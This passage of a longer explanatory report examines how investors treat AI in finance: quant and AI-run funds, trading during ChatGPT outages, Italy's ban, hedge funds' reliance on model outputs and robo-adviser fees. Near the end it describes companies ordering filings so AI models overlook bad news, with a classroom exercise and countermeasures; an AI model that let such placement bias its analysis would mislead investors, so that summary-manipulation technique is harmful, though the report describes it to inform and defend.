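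Even a lead of 20 points in one year says little about the future. Suppose that, before seeing 2025's results, an investor thought the two groups equally good, with a typical uncertainty of 3 points a year about the true gap. Suppose also that luck and market fashion typically move the gap by 15 points in any one year. By the rule for weighting two forecasts, the new result deserves a weight of

(1/15²) / (1/15² + 1/3²) ≈ 0.04

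so a lead of 20.3 points should raise the expected future gap to about 0.8 points a year. At a lead of 10 points, the figure is 0.4. The inputs are invented, but they would have to be very different to justify filling a fund in two hours on the strength of 2025 alone.

Investors kept putting money into Chinese quantitative funds even as the funds' advantage over the market shrank. Many of the most popular products are index-enhanced funds, which stay close to an index and use a model to try to beat it. In the first half of 2026 they beat the CSI 300, CSI 500 and CSI 1000 indices by 5.0, 2.8 and 2.9 percentage points respectively, according to Citic figures in 券商中国's *韩国因子刷屏，千亿量化崛起，行业来到新拐点？* (2026), a Chinese brokerage-news report. All three margins were well below those of a year earlier, and the CSI 1000 margin had fallen by more than 11 percentage points. This is probably partly because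 firms now use similar data and models, so they compete for the same mispriced shares.

The column *量化私募上半年增长超万亿元，A股散户投资者如何战胜量化？* (郭, 2026) puts long-only quantitative assets at 1.83 trillion yuan at the end of June, up 1.1 trillion since January. Even a 20% return on the starting 0.73 trillion would explain only about 0.15 trillion of that rise, so most of it must have been new money. Human-run long-only funds also grew, by more than 600 billion yuan, so investors were not simply leaving human managers for machines.

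### Trust in machines or pursuit of returns

Some investors seem to value the technology itself. The brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities told clients that investors increasingly choose managers for their AI capabilities as well as their track records, and some firms advertise those capabilities heavily. A brokerage's description of its market is weak evidence, though. The firms with the best AI also tended to have the best recent returns, so investors may have been choosing them for their returns.

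Chinese investors had shown the same enthusiasm for human managers. In 2022 Zhou Yingbo, a well-known fund manager, left a large fund company to start Yunzhou Capital. Its assets passed 10 billion yuan within three months of its first product launch, according to 杨 (2026), in *百亿私募的“量化时刻”*, a Chinese newspaper report. Yunzhou lost money in 2022 and 2023, and by mid-2026 its assets had fallen below 5 billion yuan, although its results had improved since late 2024. By then 71 of the 141 hedge-fund managers with more than 10 billion yuan were quantitative firms. Investors rushed to a famous stock picker and then slowly withdrew, much as they did with quantitative funds, which suggests that they chased good results without caring much who or what had produced them.

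Lingjun's recovery also suggests that the trading ban of 2024 did not create a lasting aversion to the firm's models. Its funds returned more than 70% on average in 2025, after the firm had tightened its risk controls. Its offshore business has since raised at least $300 million from American and Southeast Asian investors, according to Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge fund assets hit record $1.37tn as global investors seek diversification* (2026). Foreign institutions had plenty of other choices and could easily have invested elsewhere if the ban had put them off.

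Investors become suspicious of quantitative funds again when prices fall. Small companies' shares slumped again in July 2026, and 73 products linked to the CSI 1000 lost an average of 14% in a week. The index fell by more than 12%, so most of the loss came from the market, not the models. A 32-year-old first-time buyer surnamed Chen decided to withdraw after losing nearly 19% in two weeks, according to 中财网's *量化基金两周自由落体暴跌 富豪投资者巨亏20%* (2026). She had expected steady returns whatever the market did, so her complaint was about a product she had misunderstood. She would probably also have left a human manager who lost as much that quickly.

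Other investors blamed quantitative funds for the fall itself, a suspicion that goes back to China's 2015 crash. Wu (2026) reports in *Quant funds blamed for China's market decline. Data suggests they softened fall* that data showed the funds had been net buyers during the decline. Blaming them was a source effect, since critics objected to the kind of trader and were wrong about the trades. The broader worry has some basis, because Miguel and Chen cite research in which forced sales by quantitative funds disturbed markets much more than those by traditional funds. But someone who believes that machines harm the market may still buy a quantitative fund, since that is different from believing that machines invest badly.

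The best test of investors' trust in models is whether they stay invested after poor results. One such test began in October 2026, when the main Chinese index had its worst month in more than a decade. All six long-only quantitative strategies tracked by China Merchants Futures fell by more than 10% and lagged their benchmarks, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026). Chinese hedge funds held a record 9.1 trillion yuan in September, before those losses. Withdrawals from quantitative funds in the following months would be evidence of aversion to models only if they exceeded withdrawals from human-run funds with similar losses. If investors stayed even where human managers had done better, that would be the first strong sign in China that they trust the models themselves.

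## Hedge funds that say AI makes their investment decisions

Some hedge funds tell investors that AI produces the forecasts behind their trades. These funds are a better guide to how investors regard AI than quantitative funds in general, which can run on rules that people wrote decades ago. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the AI funds beat other hedge funds until about 2017 but have had no detectable lead since. They also found no evidence that investors gave a fund extra money just for saying it used AI. This is fairly good evidence that investors don't favor funds for using AI, but weaker evidence that they don't penalize them for it.

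### Separating AI that decides from AI that assists

Many investment firms mention AI in their documents, often in a warning. Bridgewater Associates, one of the largest hedge fund firms, warns in *AIA Labs* that the output of its AI tools "will inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error". A firm whose staff only use a chatbot to summarise documents might print a similar warning, so a search for "artificial intelligence" would not distinguish it from Bridgewater.

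For *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (NBER, 2026), Chen and colleagues had a language model sort more than 116,000 disclosures that investment advisers filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2012 and 2024. The categories ranged from "AI-Autonomous", for advisers whose AI makes the investment decisions itself, to "AI Risk Disclosure", for those that mention AI only in a disclaimer. The researchers also matched the filings with job advertisements to measure how actively each adviser was recruiting AI staff, which is a useful check because hiring costs more than mentioning AI in a filing.

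An adviser may run several funds and use AI in only one, so Chen and colleagues applied a similar classification to the strategy descriptions of 7,896 individual US hedge funds. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned techniques for using AI to build predictive models and generate trading signals.

These descriptions still come from the managers themselves. Leung, Wong and Lu (2025), in *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, used a similar method on mutual funds and cautioned that the disclosures might be inaccurate and that people might still make some of the decisions. Other funds use AI without saying so and are counted in the comparison group. Both errors tend to shrink the measured gap in returns. They matter less for flows, because investors can respond to a claim even if it is false.

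Estimates of how many funds use AI depend heavily on the definition. Leung and colleagues classified 4,827 of 87,090 equity funds, or 5.5%, as AI-driven. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), from the EU securities regulator ESMA, found that 145 of 44,000 funds, or 0.3%, used AI, and judged AI to be the main driver of decisions in about 30% of those. ESMA counted AI as the main driver in a fund that chose shares primarily with an AI scoring model, but not in one whose manager used machine learning to "help identify" promising shares.

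### Size and returns

AI-driven funds made up 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024. Their share of US hedge fund assets was between 0.3% and 0.6% from 2014 to 2020, then rose to between 1.2% and 1.4% from 2022. Their shares of funds and assets imply that the average AI fund was roughly half the size of the average hedge fund. The size gap between quantitative and human-run mutual funds was about the same. The hedge fund gap is just as hard to interpret, because AI funds mostly trade a wide range of liquid assets on macroeconomic trends, and allocators may want less of that strategy whether people or machines run it.

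Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or 6 points a year. Each year, that monthly lead shrank by about 0.06 points. At that rate, a lead of 0.5 points in 2011, the midpoint of 2005 to 2016, would have reached zero in about 2019. The funds that adopted AI early lost their lead too, so the decline was not caused by weak funds adopting it later.

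The early lead probably rests on few funds, since AI-driven funds held almost none of the industry's money until about 2012. Hedge funds also choose whether to report to databases, and they often start reporting after strong returns. This would exaggerate the lead only if AI funds did it more often than other funds, which is possible because they were a new kind of fund and needed to prove themselves.

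AI hedge funds that beat other hedge funds did not necessarily beat the share market. Alpha Architect (2024) cites a review by Buczynski and colleagues in which an index of AI hedge funds gained 115% between January 2011 and January 2020, while the S&P 500 gained 210%. But hedge funds usually take less market risk than the index, so they should lag when share prices rise strongly.

To check whether AI funds just belonged to better firms, Chen and colleagues compared them with "sibling" funds that the same adviser ran without AI. The AI funds outperformed their siblings by about 0.35 percentage points a month, which suggests that the strategy had value. But an adviser may give its AI fund the best staff, or launch one only in markets where it expects AI to work. The siblings may also benefit from the adviser's AI, in which case the gap would understate the AI's value. The gap is an average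 over the period studied, so it doesn't show that AI funds still beat their siblings today.

### Whether disclosing AI attracted money

NBER reports no evidence that investors directed more capital to funds because of AI disclosures alone, without demonstrated returns. To see what this rules out, imagine two funds with the same returns, size, age and strategy, only one of which says that it uses AI. A simple test of whether investors treat them differently would be

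flow = a + d·AI + b·return + controls + e

where AI is 1 if the fund says that AI drives its decisions and 0 otherwise. A positive d is an AI premium and a negative d is an AI penalty. The finding amounts to a d that is not detectably above zero.

AI could still attract money indirectly, by raising returns. With the flow-performance sensitivity of 0.3 used as an example earlier, a fund that outperforms by 6 percentage points a year would attract extra inflows of 1.8% of assets. But if two funds have the same returns, the one that advertises AI apparently attracts no extra money. This is evidence that hedge fund investors were not chasing a fashionable label, even in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

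Investors' indifference to the AI label was reasonable after 2017, when the label no longer predicted better returns. Before then, investors who ignored it gave up about 6 percentage points of return a year on average. Few could have known this at the time, because the record was short and the funds were small.

The evidence against a penalty is weaker for three reasons. The finding concerns extra money, so it doesn't directly address whether AI funds received less than they deserved. As with quantitative mutual funds, the flows also leave out people who refuse to invest at all, whose absence may partly explain why AI funds are small. Hedge fund flows are also noisy. If there are 100 AI funds and annual flows typically vary by 40 percentage points from fund to fund, the standard error of the AI funds' average flow is 40/√100 = 4 points, so one year's data could miss a premium or a penalty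 of up to about 8 points. Several years of data would narrow this margin but not eliminate it.

Many institutions also know how a fund makes its decisions before they invest, so a new sentence about AI in a regulatory filing would not change their behaviour even if they felt strongly about AI.

The rise in AI funds' share of assets after 2020 doesn't contradict the flow result, because it could have happened without investors becoming more enthusiastic. New funds could have opened, existing ones could have had a few good years, or managers could have rewritten their descriptions to mention AI.

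### A possible reason to pay a premium

Returns are not the only thing that an allocator wants from a fund. Chen and colleagues found that AI-driven funds moved together less than other funds in the same strategy category. The average correlation between two AI funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds. If an allocator splits money equally among n funds, each with volatility σ and an average correlation of ρ with the others, the volatility of the whole is

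σ√[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

This gives 0.34σ for ten AI funds and 0.46σ for ten other funds. The AI funds would therefore carry about 25% less risk for the same average return, which would justify somewhat larger inflows.

However, investors could hardly have relied on this, because the researchers reversed their finding. The August 2025 version of the paper reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds did, and the 2026 version reports the opposite. The result evidently depends on the measure used. Leung and colleagues, who looked at trades instead of returns, found that AI-driven equity funds traded more alike than other equity funds did.

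### Bridgewater's AIA fund

Bridgewater raised nearly $2 billion for an AI-run fund that had almost no record. According to *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024), the fund started trading in July 2024 with money from more than half a dozen clients. Bridgewater had tested the strategy since late 2023 with about $100 million of its flagship fund, Pure Alpha.

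Pure Alpha is also systematic, but its rules come from people. In AIA, people train a machine that determines the rules, according to an Institutional Investor article that Bridgewater quotes. People still help with risk management, data and trade execution. Greg Jensen, who runs the fund, told Basak that investors often asked how Bridgewater would stop the machine from getting out of control. The clients therefore knew that a machine was making the decisions, and some had doubts about it.

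Bridgewater says only that its AI systems manage "billions of dollars". The returns below come from unnamed people whom Bloomberg and Reuters quoted, as reported in Kumar (2026), *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*; Sen (2026), *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*; and Hedgeweek (2026), *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds*.

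| Period | AIA | Pure Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 34% |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 16.4% (to 29 September) | 18.4% |

An investor who put $100 into each fund at the start of 2025 would have had about $129 in AIA and $159 in Pure Alpha by the end of September 2026. These returns are not adjusted for risk, and Pure Alpha may be the riskier fund. AIA has returned a respectable average of 13.2% a year since late 2023. Pure Alpha earned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so clients had little reason to prefer it on its record when AIA opened.

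AIA had raised more than $5 billion by January 2026. Returns could account for only a few hundred million dollars of the increase from $2 billion, so clients must have added at least $2.5 billion. Sen put the fund at about $4.5 billion in July, but $5 billion growing at 8.1% would have become $5.4 billion. The difference suggests that clients withdrew up to $0.9 billion. However, the two figures may not be comparable, because money "raised" can include commitments that clients have not yet paid in. If some clients did leave, the fund's 2025 return, which was 23 points below Pure Alpha's, would be enough to explain why.

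Bridgewater had been in business for almost 50 years, so clients could judge the firm even though they could not yet judge the fund. An unknown firm with the same software would probably have raised far less, so the launch may not be a real exception to the finding that AI attracts no money without returns. A better comparison would be with a new Bridgewater fund run by people, but none opened alongside AIA.

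### Mutual funds and AIEQ

An earlier study was more favourable to AI. Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren's *Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?* (2022), which Alpha Architect summarises, compared 15 AI-powered American mutual funds with 300 quantitative and 611 human-run ones from November 2017 to December 2019. The AI funds beat the human-run funds but not the market, and their risk-adjusted returns were not statistically significant. The study attributes their advantage over human-run funds to lower trading costs, somewhat better stock selection, and less of the common tendency to sell winners too early and hold on to losers.

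Lower trading costs can't explain a large lead. The AI funds' turnover was 31%, compared with 72% for human-run funds. If replacing a whole portfolio costs 0.5%, the saving is about 0.2 percentage points a year. Fifteen funds over 26 months is too small a sample to separate skill from luck.

Later research has mostly found that AI-using funds perform about as well as human-managed ones. ESMA cites Praxmarer and Simon (2024), who identified 103 AI-using funds among 44,582 American mutual funds and found little difference in performance. ESMA's own comparison found no significant gap in returns or alpha. But Yiming Zhang, who measured AI use by hiring, found that funds with more AI staff did better. That measure also includes firms whose AI assists human managers, so both results could be right.

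AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund whose software picks its shares, launched on 18 October 2017 with no track record. The Evidence-Based Investor reports that it raised more than $70 million within a few weeks, which is some evidence of an initial premium for novelty. By August 2022 it held about $120 million. That growth would imply net inflows of only about $50 million in almost five years if the fund had earned nothing, and none if it had earned 12% a year. ESSEC Metalab notes that AIEQ has lagged well behind the S&P 500, which is an obvious reason for investors to lose interest.

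The strongest hint of an AI penalty comes from Europe. Funds that declared AI use had mostly net outflows in the three years to early 2024, and their flows as a share of assets were almost always worse than those of other EU funds. Performance was similar, so investors could have been discounting the AI funds. However, about half of the AI funds were equity funds, while the 34,000 funds in the comparison group covered every major type, and ESMA did not adjust the flows for this difference. The AI funds also held only about €13 billion, so a few large withdrawals could have moved the average.

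Only a third of these funds had AI or machine learning in their names, so many investors in the rest may not have known that their fund used it. Investors in the funds with such names almost certainly knew, and those funds had alternating inflows and outflows, which is hard to reconcile with a steady aversion to AI.

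## Investors who use AI analysis themselves

Unlike clients of an AI-run fund, who have to trust someone else's machine, investors with a chatbot can get machine-made analysis directly and decide each time how much of it to use. Trading in American shares fell when ChatGPT went down, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts while the country blocked it, and by 2024 nearly 60% of hedge fund companies traded as though they were using it. These results are hard to reconcile with a general refusal to use machine analysis. It is much less clear whether users give the analysis the right weight.

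### What an interruption can measure

If investors ignored a chatbot's answers, nothing would change when it stopped working. Suppose that its users account for a share s of trading volume, and that without it they abandon or postpone a fraction d of their trades. Volume then falls by

fall = s × d

A 6% fall in trades could mean that users make 12% of all trades and drop half of their trades, or that they make 60% and drop a tenth.

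Neither number measures the weight investors give the machine's forecast, as defined in the earlier benchmark. For example, an investor might ask ChatGPT to summarise a long filing, disagree with the summary's optimism and sell. That investor needs the tool to trade but gives its opinion no weight. To learn whether users follow a tool's advice, researchers have to compare the direction of users' trades with the direction of the advice.

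### When ChatGPT went down

ChatGPT failed eight times during American trading hours between February and August 2023, for between 18 minutes and four hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading volume fell significantly during these outages. Ordinary trading patterns are unlikely to explain the fall, because the outages came on different days and at different times. The researchers also checked that no other services had failed at the same time. Two articles from the researchers' university differ on the size of the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* at roughly 6%.

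Trading volume began to fall only about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage. Programs that needed ChatGPT to place orders would have stopped immediately, so investors were probably using it to process information before they traded. Volume fell more for companies with fresh news and for those whose institutional owners trade often. Institutions also reduced their trading more than retail investors did.

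Even a 6% fall in trading volume is a large effect for a product less than a year old, and the estimate rests on only eight outages. Each outage affects all shares at the same time, so thousands of shares do not amount to thousands of independent tests. If market volume typically differs by 20% from its average for a given time of day, the average over eight outages would differ by about 7% through chance alone (20/√8). The larger falls for companies with fresh news are harder to attribute to chance.

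*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines only retail trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days, for 2,340 stocks. Retail volume fell by 5.6% during the outages and the number of retail trades by 6.3%. With the margin of error, the fall in volume could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, but a placebo test found no effect.

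Both studies also found that prices were less volatile during outages and that trades moved them less. Cheng and colleagues conclude that informed traders had withdrawn, and report that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run, whereas He concludes that ChatGPT had been making retail investors trade alike. The strongest common pattern in share prices explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns in normal periods and 11.4% during outages. With ChatGPT available, prices also kept falling for some minutes after heavy retail selling and then recovered within days, as they would if the sellers had overreacted. This pattern weakened during outages.

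If the second interpretation is right, retail investors were giving the tool too much weight. However, that study found that abnormal turnover, its measure of disagreement among investors, rose during the outages, whereas the earlier study found that trading volume fell. The two studies cover different shares and periods, which may explain the conflict.

WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research comparing the direction of investors' trades with AI sentiment, a model's positive or negative rating of information about a company. Retail trades began to line up with AI sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the alignment fell away during outages. These changes come closer to showing that users followed the tool than alignment alone would, because short sellers' trades had matched AI sentiment for years before ChatGPT existed.

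Outages are becoming a weaker test of how much investors rely on AI. Cheng told Lee that large institutions now use several competing models, so losing one matters less. If an outage has only a small effect today, investors may have switched to Claude or Gemini.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

OpenAI cut off users in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and restored the service on 28 April. The ban came without warning and lasted much longer than any of the outages.

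Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study financial analysts. The ban also hurt Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI, which lost about 9% relative to similar European ones, so analysts might have changed their output because the companies' prospects had changed. The researchers therefore compared analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian company in the same month. Their sample had 177 analysts and 112 companies, and they identified the analysts in Italy by the country code of their office phone numbers.

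The likelihood that a company's Italy-based analysts issued any forecast in a month fell by 10.9% relative to its foreign analysts. This almost certainly means percentage points, since the regression's outcome is 1 or 0. The number of forecasts per analyst fell by 0.14, about a tenth of a standard deviation, so analysts kept working but wrote somewhat less.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), gives stronger evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. Detection software found less AI use by Italian analysts during the ban. The effects were larger for analysts with a technical background and for those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Forecasts also became less accurate.

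Bertomeu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the ban whether ChatGPT had been influencing the forecasts or only speeding up related work. The second seems more likely, because few of the analysts Christ and colleagues surveyed used AI mainly to produce forecasts.

Losing access to ChatGPT appears to have affected investors in Italy too. Bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened, especially for companies with few institutional owners or analysts. They widened less for companies with many foreign owners, who still had access. Turnover also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant when the researchers used only British companies for comparison.

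Some Italians got around the ban with software that disguised their location, which would make these estimates too small. The estimates could also be off in either direction because the study compares April with January to March of the same year. If analysts in Italy usually publish less than foreign ones in April, the estimates would count that difference as an effect of the ban.

### What hedge funds' trades reveal

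Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred hedge funds' use of AI from the shareholdings that large investment managers report to the US regulator every quarter. They had ChatGPT read companies' earnings calls and answer 14 questions, such as how each company expected its revenue or employment to change. Each answer became a score from −1 to 1. For every hedge fund company and quarter, they then ran two regressions to explain the changes in its holdings. One used five ordinary measures, including market value and the change in analysts' recommendations. The other added the 14 scores. The measure is

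reliance = R² with the AI scores − R² without them

where R² is the share of the variation in trades that a regression explains. If the ordinary measures explain 10% of a fund's trading and the scores raise this to 36%, reliance is 0.26, which is the sample's average.

Some of that gain is arithmetic, because adding 14 columns of random numbers to a regression also raises R². The average increase is 14/(n − 6) of the variance the five measures leave unexplained, where n is the number of shares. That is at most 0.26 for a fund with 60 shares and 0.03 for one with 500. This effect probably explains why average reliance is so high in a sample that starts in 2016, long before ChatGPT.

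Sheng and colleagues used an F-test, which adjusts for the number of scores and shares, to decide which funds had adopted AI. About 3% of the funds passed before 2021. The proportion reached 23% at the end of 2022, or 21% after subtracting likely false positives, then more than 40% in 2023 and close to 60% in 2024. The early rise is suspiciously fast, because each figure averages four quarters and ChatGPT became public only on 30 November 2022. But programmers had access to the underlying model from March of that year, and a survey of 45 hedge funds found a similar time trend.

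After mid-2022, funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than funds at the 25th percentile. The paper's abstract describes this as the gap between adopters and non-adopters. The returns are calculated from the funds' reported shareholdings, so they differ from what clients received after fees, short sales and trades within the quarter.

The arithmetic problem matters for the return tests because they use the reliance measure. The researchers controlled for a fund's size, age, turnover, risk and past return, but not for how many shares it held. If funds with few holdings did better after mid-2022 for some other reason, part of the gain would have nothing to do with AI. A real effect would better explain why a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance went with an extra return of 1.32% a quarter at funds that had recruited AI specialists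 before ChatGPT's release, compared with 0.25% at other funds.

Larger, older and more active hedge fund companies gained from using AI, while small, young and less active ones did not gain significantly. Other investment companies, such as mutual fund managers, used more AI over time, but their raw returns fell as they relied on it more, and only one risk-adjusted measure showed a weak improvement. The researchers suggest that these firms have narrower mandates and lack the data and staff to use the tools well. Mutual fund managers who ignored ChatGPT in 2023 apparently lost little, so low use among them is not good evidence that they discount AI analysis.

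A fund can also rely on the scores in this sense without following them, since one that always did the opposite of what they suggested would have a high R² too. Sheng and colleagues tried to address this by separating trades that agreed with the AI signals from trades that didn't. Those that agreed earned an average of 2.57% over the next quarter, and the others earned 0.35%. But the researchers worked out what the AI "recommended" by fitting the scores to each fund's own trades in the same quarter. The comparison therefore shows that funds made money when they traded on the scores in their usual way, which isn't quite the same as following ChatGPT's advice.

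The advantage may be fading. In 2022, bid-ask spreads were wider for shares held heavily by funds with high reliance on AI, a sign that some traders knew more than others. By 2024 the effect had disappeared, which the researchers attribute to most funds having the same tool.

### What private investors ask

*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 retail investors, about half of them customers of Public, a brokerage app with its own chatbot. About 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform investment decisions. Of these, 41% used it rarely and 32% at least weekly. The most common uses were interpreting financial data (44%) and defining financial terms (41%). An investor can use AI to define terms without giving any weight to its opinion of a share.

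Customers asked Public's chatbot more than 40,000 questions, most often to have something explained. They also asked it to find shares that met certain criteria, which is closer to taking advice.

Besides doubting AI's reliability, respondents worried about data privacy (50%) and the quality of responses (46%). An investor could avoid a tool because of privacy concerns while still trusting its analysis. Among users, 80% planned to continue, while 47% of non-users planned to start. Using AI may reassure people, or those it didn't reassure may have already stopped.

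*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.7 million share-related queries to one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. People asked more questions around company announcements, but mostly in line with media coverage. Over time, their questions became more specific and used financial terms from earlier answers.

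Users were more likely to keep using the platform after concise answers and after trading signals that pointed the right way. Giving more weight to a source that has been right seems sensible, but a few signals are a poor test. If a tool is right 55% of the time, which would be valuable to a trader, about 42% of users would see at least two wrong signals in their first three. Those who then left would be abandoning a good forecaster, much as participants did in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues.

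The average sentiment of the platform's answers was also correlated with shares' same-day abnormal returns, especially where users had rated the answers highly. Users may have traded on the answers, or the answers may have reflected news that had already moved the price. Ecker and colleagues call their evidence descriptive.

### Good reasons to hold back

An investor who consults one model gets one opinion among several. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading models judge the sentiment of news headlines and predict share returns, and found that they differed substantially. The differences came from systematic differences in reasoning, not from noise. An identity gives the least that such disagreement can cost. If mᵢ is each model's forecast, m̄ is their average and r is the actual return, then

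average of (mᵢ − r)² = (m̄ − r)² + average of (mᵢ − m̄)²

If the models' forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the typical error of a single model is at least 5 points, whatever the return turns out to be. An investor can average the forecasts to remove the error that comes from the models' disagreement, but averaging doesn't remove any mistake they share. Cheng Qiang warned in the interview with Lee that if everyone traded on one tool there would "only be one voice in the market".

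Models can also estimate a gamble's probabilities well and still recommend the wrong choice. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* tested eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Cues unrelated to the payoffs changed the models' investment recommendations, but the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct. An investor could reasonably give a lot of weight to a model's probability estimates and much less to its recommendation.

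According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article names none of them, so the practice may be rare. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago has students try it in class. They can reorder an annual report, for example by moving its seventh section to the front, but may not rewrite it. Some models give less weight to the middle of a long document, so bad news placed there has less effect on their conclusions. Other students then try to undo the bias.

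The benchmark for how much weight investors should give a model's forecasts assumes that the forecasts are unbiased. When a company puts bad news in the middle of a filing, where a model is more likely to miss it, the model's errors tend to favour the company. Averaging several models wouldn't help if they all miss material in the middle. An investor could instead ask about each section separately, or feed in the filing several times with its sections in a different order and see whether the answer changes.

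### An input or a decision-maker

Investors who ask a chatbot for analysis decide each time how much to rely on its answer, and can ignore it if it looks wrong. Investors who delegate to AI, such as clients of AI-run funds, accept its judgment on every trade until they withdraw. Most investors in Vanguard's survey were uncomfortable with AI acting on their behalf, but someone with that view could still ask it questions every day. Heavy use of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that investors would let one manage their money.

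Automated trading doesn't always mean delegating to AI either. *AIDA* (2026) matches 5,868 outages at AI providers with trading on two linked blockchains, Ethereum and Base, where bots profit from small price gaps. During the outages, the launch of new trading code stalled, but the bots already running kept trading. People had used AI to write the software, which then traded without calling a model. New programs also appeared mostly on weekdays, which suggests that people were still commissioning them.

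The number of Ethereum addresses engaged in this kind of arbitrage quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, partly because code became cheaper to write. But a study that looked only at trading volume during AI outages would have found no reliance on AI. The same may be true of share trading, because a fund that used a model to design its strategy doesn't need the model during a later outage.

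## Fees, costs and the incentive to delegate to machines

A discount on machine analysis lowers the price a provider can charge, but automation also lowers the provider's costs. A firm can therefore profit from replacing people with software even if every client values the result less. Current fees give firms a strong incentive to automate the analysis, but a much weaker one to remove the person the client talks to.

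### When automation pays for the provider

Suppose a client pays R a year for a service run by people and would pay only (1 − d)R for the automated version. Automation raises the provider's profit if

Cₕ − Cₘ > d × R

where Cₕ and Cₘ are the yearly costs of serving the client with people and with software. The left side is the cost saved and the right side is the revenue lost. Here d covers every reason for paying less, so it includes both prejudice and a fair judgment that the software is worse. Both cost the provider the same today, but better software would remove only the second.

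Robo-advisers charge a median of 0.25% of assets and human advisers around 1%, according to *AI Advisory Tools at Schwab and Vanguard Spare Advisors* (Blake, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser costs the firm $150,000 a year and has 100 clients, or $1,500 per client, and that software would cost $100 per client. Automation would then save the firm $1,400 per client but reduce its fees by 0.75% of the client's assets, so it would raise profit only on balances below about $187,000. On a balance of $500,000, the firm would give up $3,750 in fees to save $1,400.

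AI can also make human advisers cheaper. If new tools let an adviser serve 150 clients, the cost per client falls to $1,000, and automation pays only below $120,000. Blake reports that AI tools launched by Schwab and Vanguard in 2026 aim to expand advisers' capacity rather than cut their numbers. In a May 2026 survey that Blake cites, 82% of advisers used AI tools, and 53% were putting the time saved into strategic client work. Using the time this way improves the service but doesn't spread an adviser's cost over more clients.

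### What households pay for a person

Betterment and Wealthfront both charge 0.25%, according to O'Shea's *Betterment vs. Wealthfront*. Vanguard's hybrid service charges about 0.30% and requires $50,000. The table shows the yearly fee in dollars.

| Balance | Software only (0.25%) | Hybrid (0.30%) | Human adviser (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $125 | $150 | $500 |
| $100,000 | $250 | $300 | $1,000 |
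| $500,000 | $1,250 | $1,500 | $5,000 |

A client with $100,000 saves $750 a year by choosing software over a traditional adviser. The adviser is worth the extra fee only if the client values the contact, advice and reassurance at more than 0.75% of assets a year. Because the difference compounds, $100,000 earning 6% a year before fees grows in 20 years to about $306,000 at the software's fee and $265,000 at the adviser's.

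A client with $100,000 can have a hybrid service for $50 a year more than software alone, so the human adviser needs to add only 0.05% of assets a year in value to justify the extra fee. After 20 years, the hybrid client would have about $3,000 less than the software-only client. At Vanguard the difference in fees may be slightly larger, at 0.10%, because Sacra's *Distribution Beats Automation in Robo Advice* gives the fee for Vanguard's fully digital service as 0.20%. Even that looks small next to the benefit of a better adviser. Greig and colleagues estimate that replacing a weak adviser with a good one was worth a one-off payment of 9.6% of a client's initial wealth, though the estimate is uncertain.

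Hybrids can charge so little because software does most of the work. At $100 an hour, the 133 minutes a year that Vanguard's better advisers spent with each client would cost about $220, not counting preparation. A $300 fee covers that and leaves about $80.

Percentage fees are a poor guide to what clients with very small or very large accounts pay. NerdWallet's *Betterment Review 2026* notes that Betterment charges a flat fee on balances of $24,000 or less unless the client makes regular deposits. A flat fee of $5 a month, for example, would be 1.2% a year on a $5,000 account. Fidelity Go charges nothing below $25,000, according to NerdWallet's *Best Robo-Advisors*. For wealthier clients, Blake argues that uncoordinated tax and estate decisions can cost more than the fee difference, which is $3,750 a year on a $500,000 account.

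### Companies and households with no human alternative

The rule gives a different answer when the alternative to a machine is nothing at all. On Seeking Alpha, trading rose by 15.6% after human articles and 8.0% after AI-assisted ones. Suppose that a writer earns x dollars for each percentage point of extra trading, and that a human article takes $200 of the writer's time and an AI-assisted one $20. (The site actually pays by subscriber views, so x stands for how much readers care about the company.)

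| Value of one point of extra trading (x) | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|
| Below $2.50 | No article |
| $2.50 to $12.80 | AI-assisted article; a human one would lose money |
| $12.80 to about $23.70 | AI-assisted article; a human one would also pay, but less |
| Above about $23.70 | Human article |

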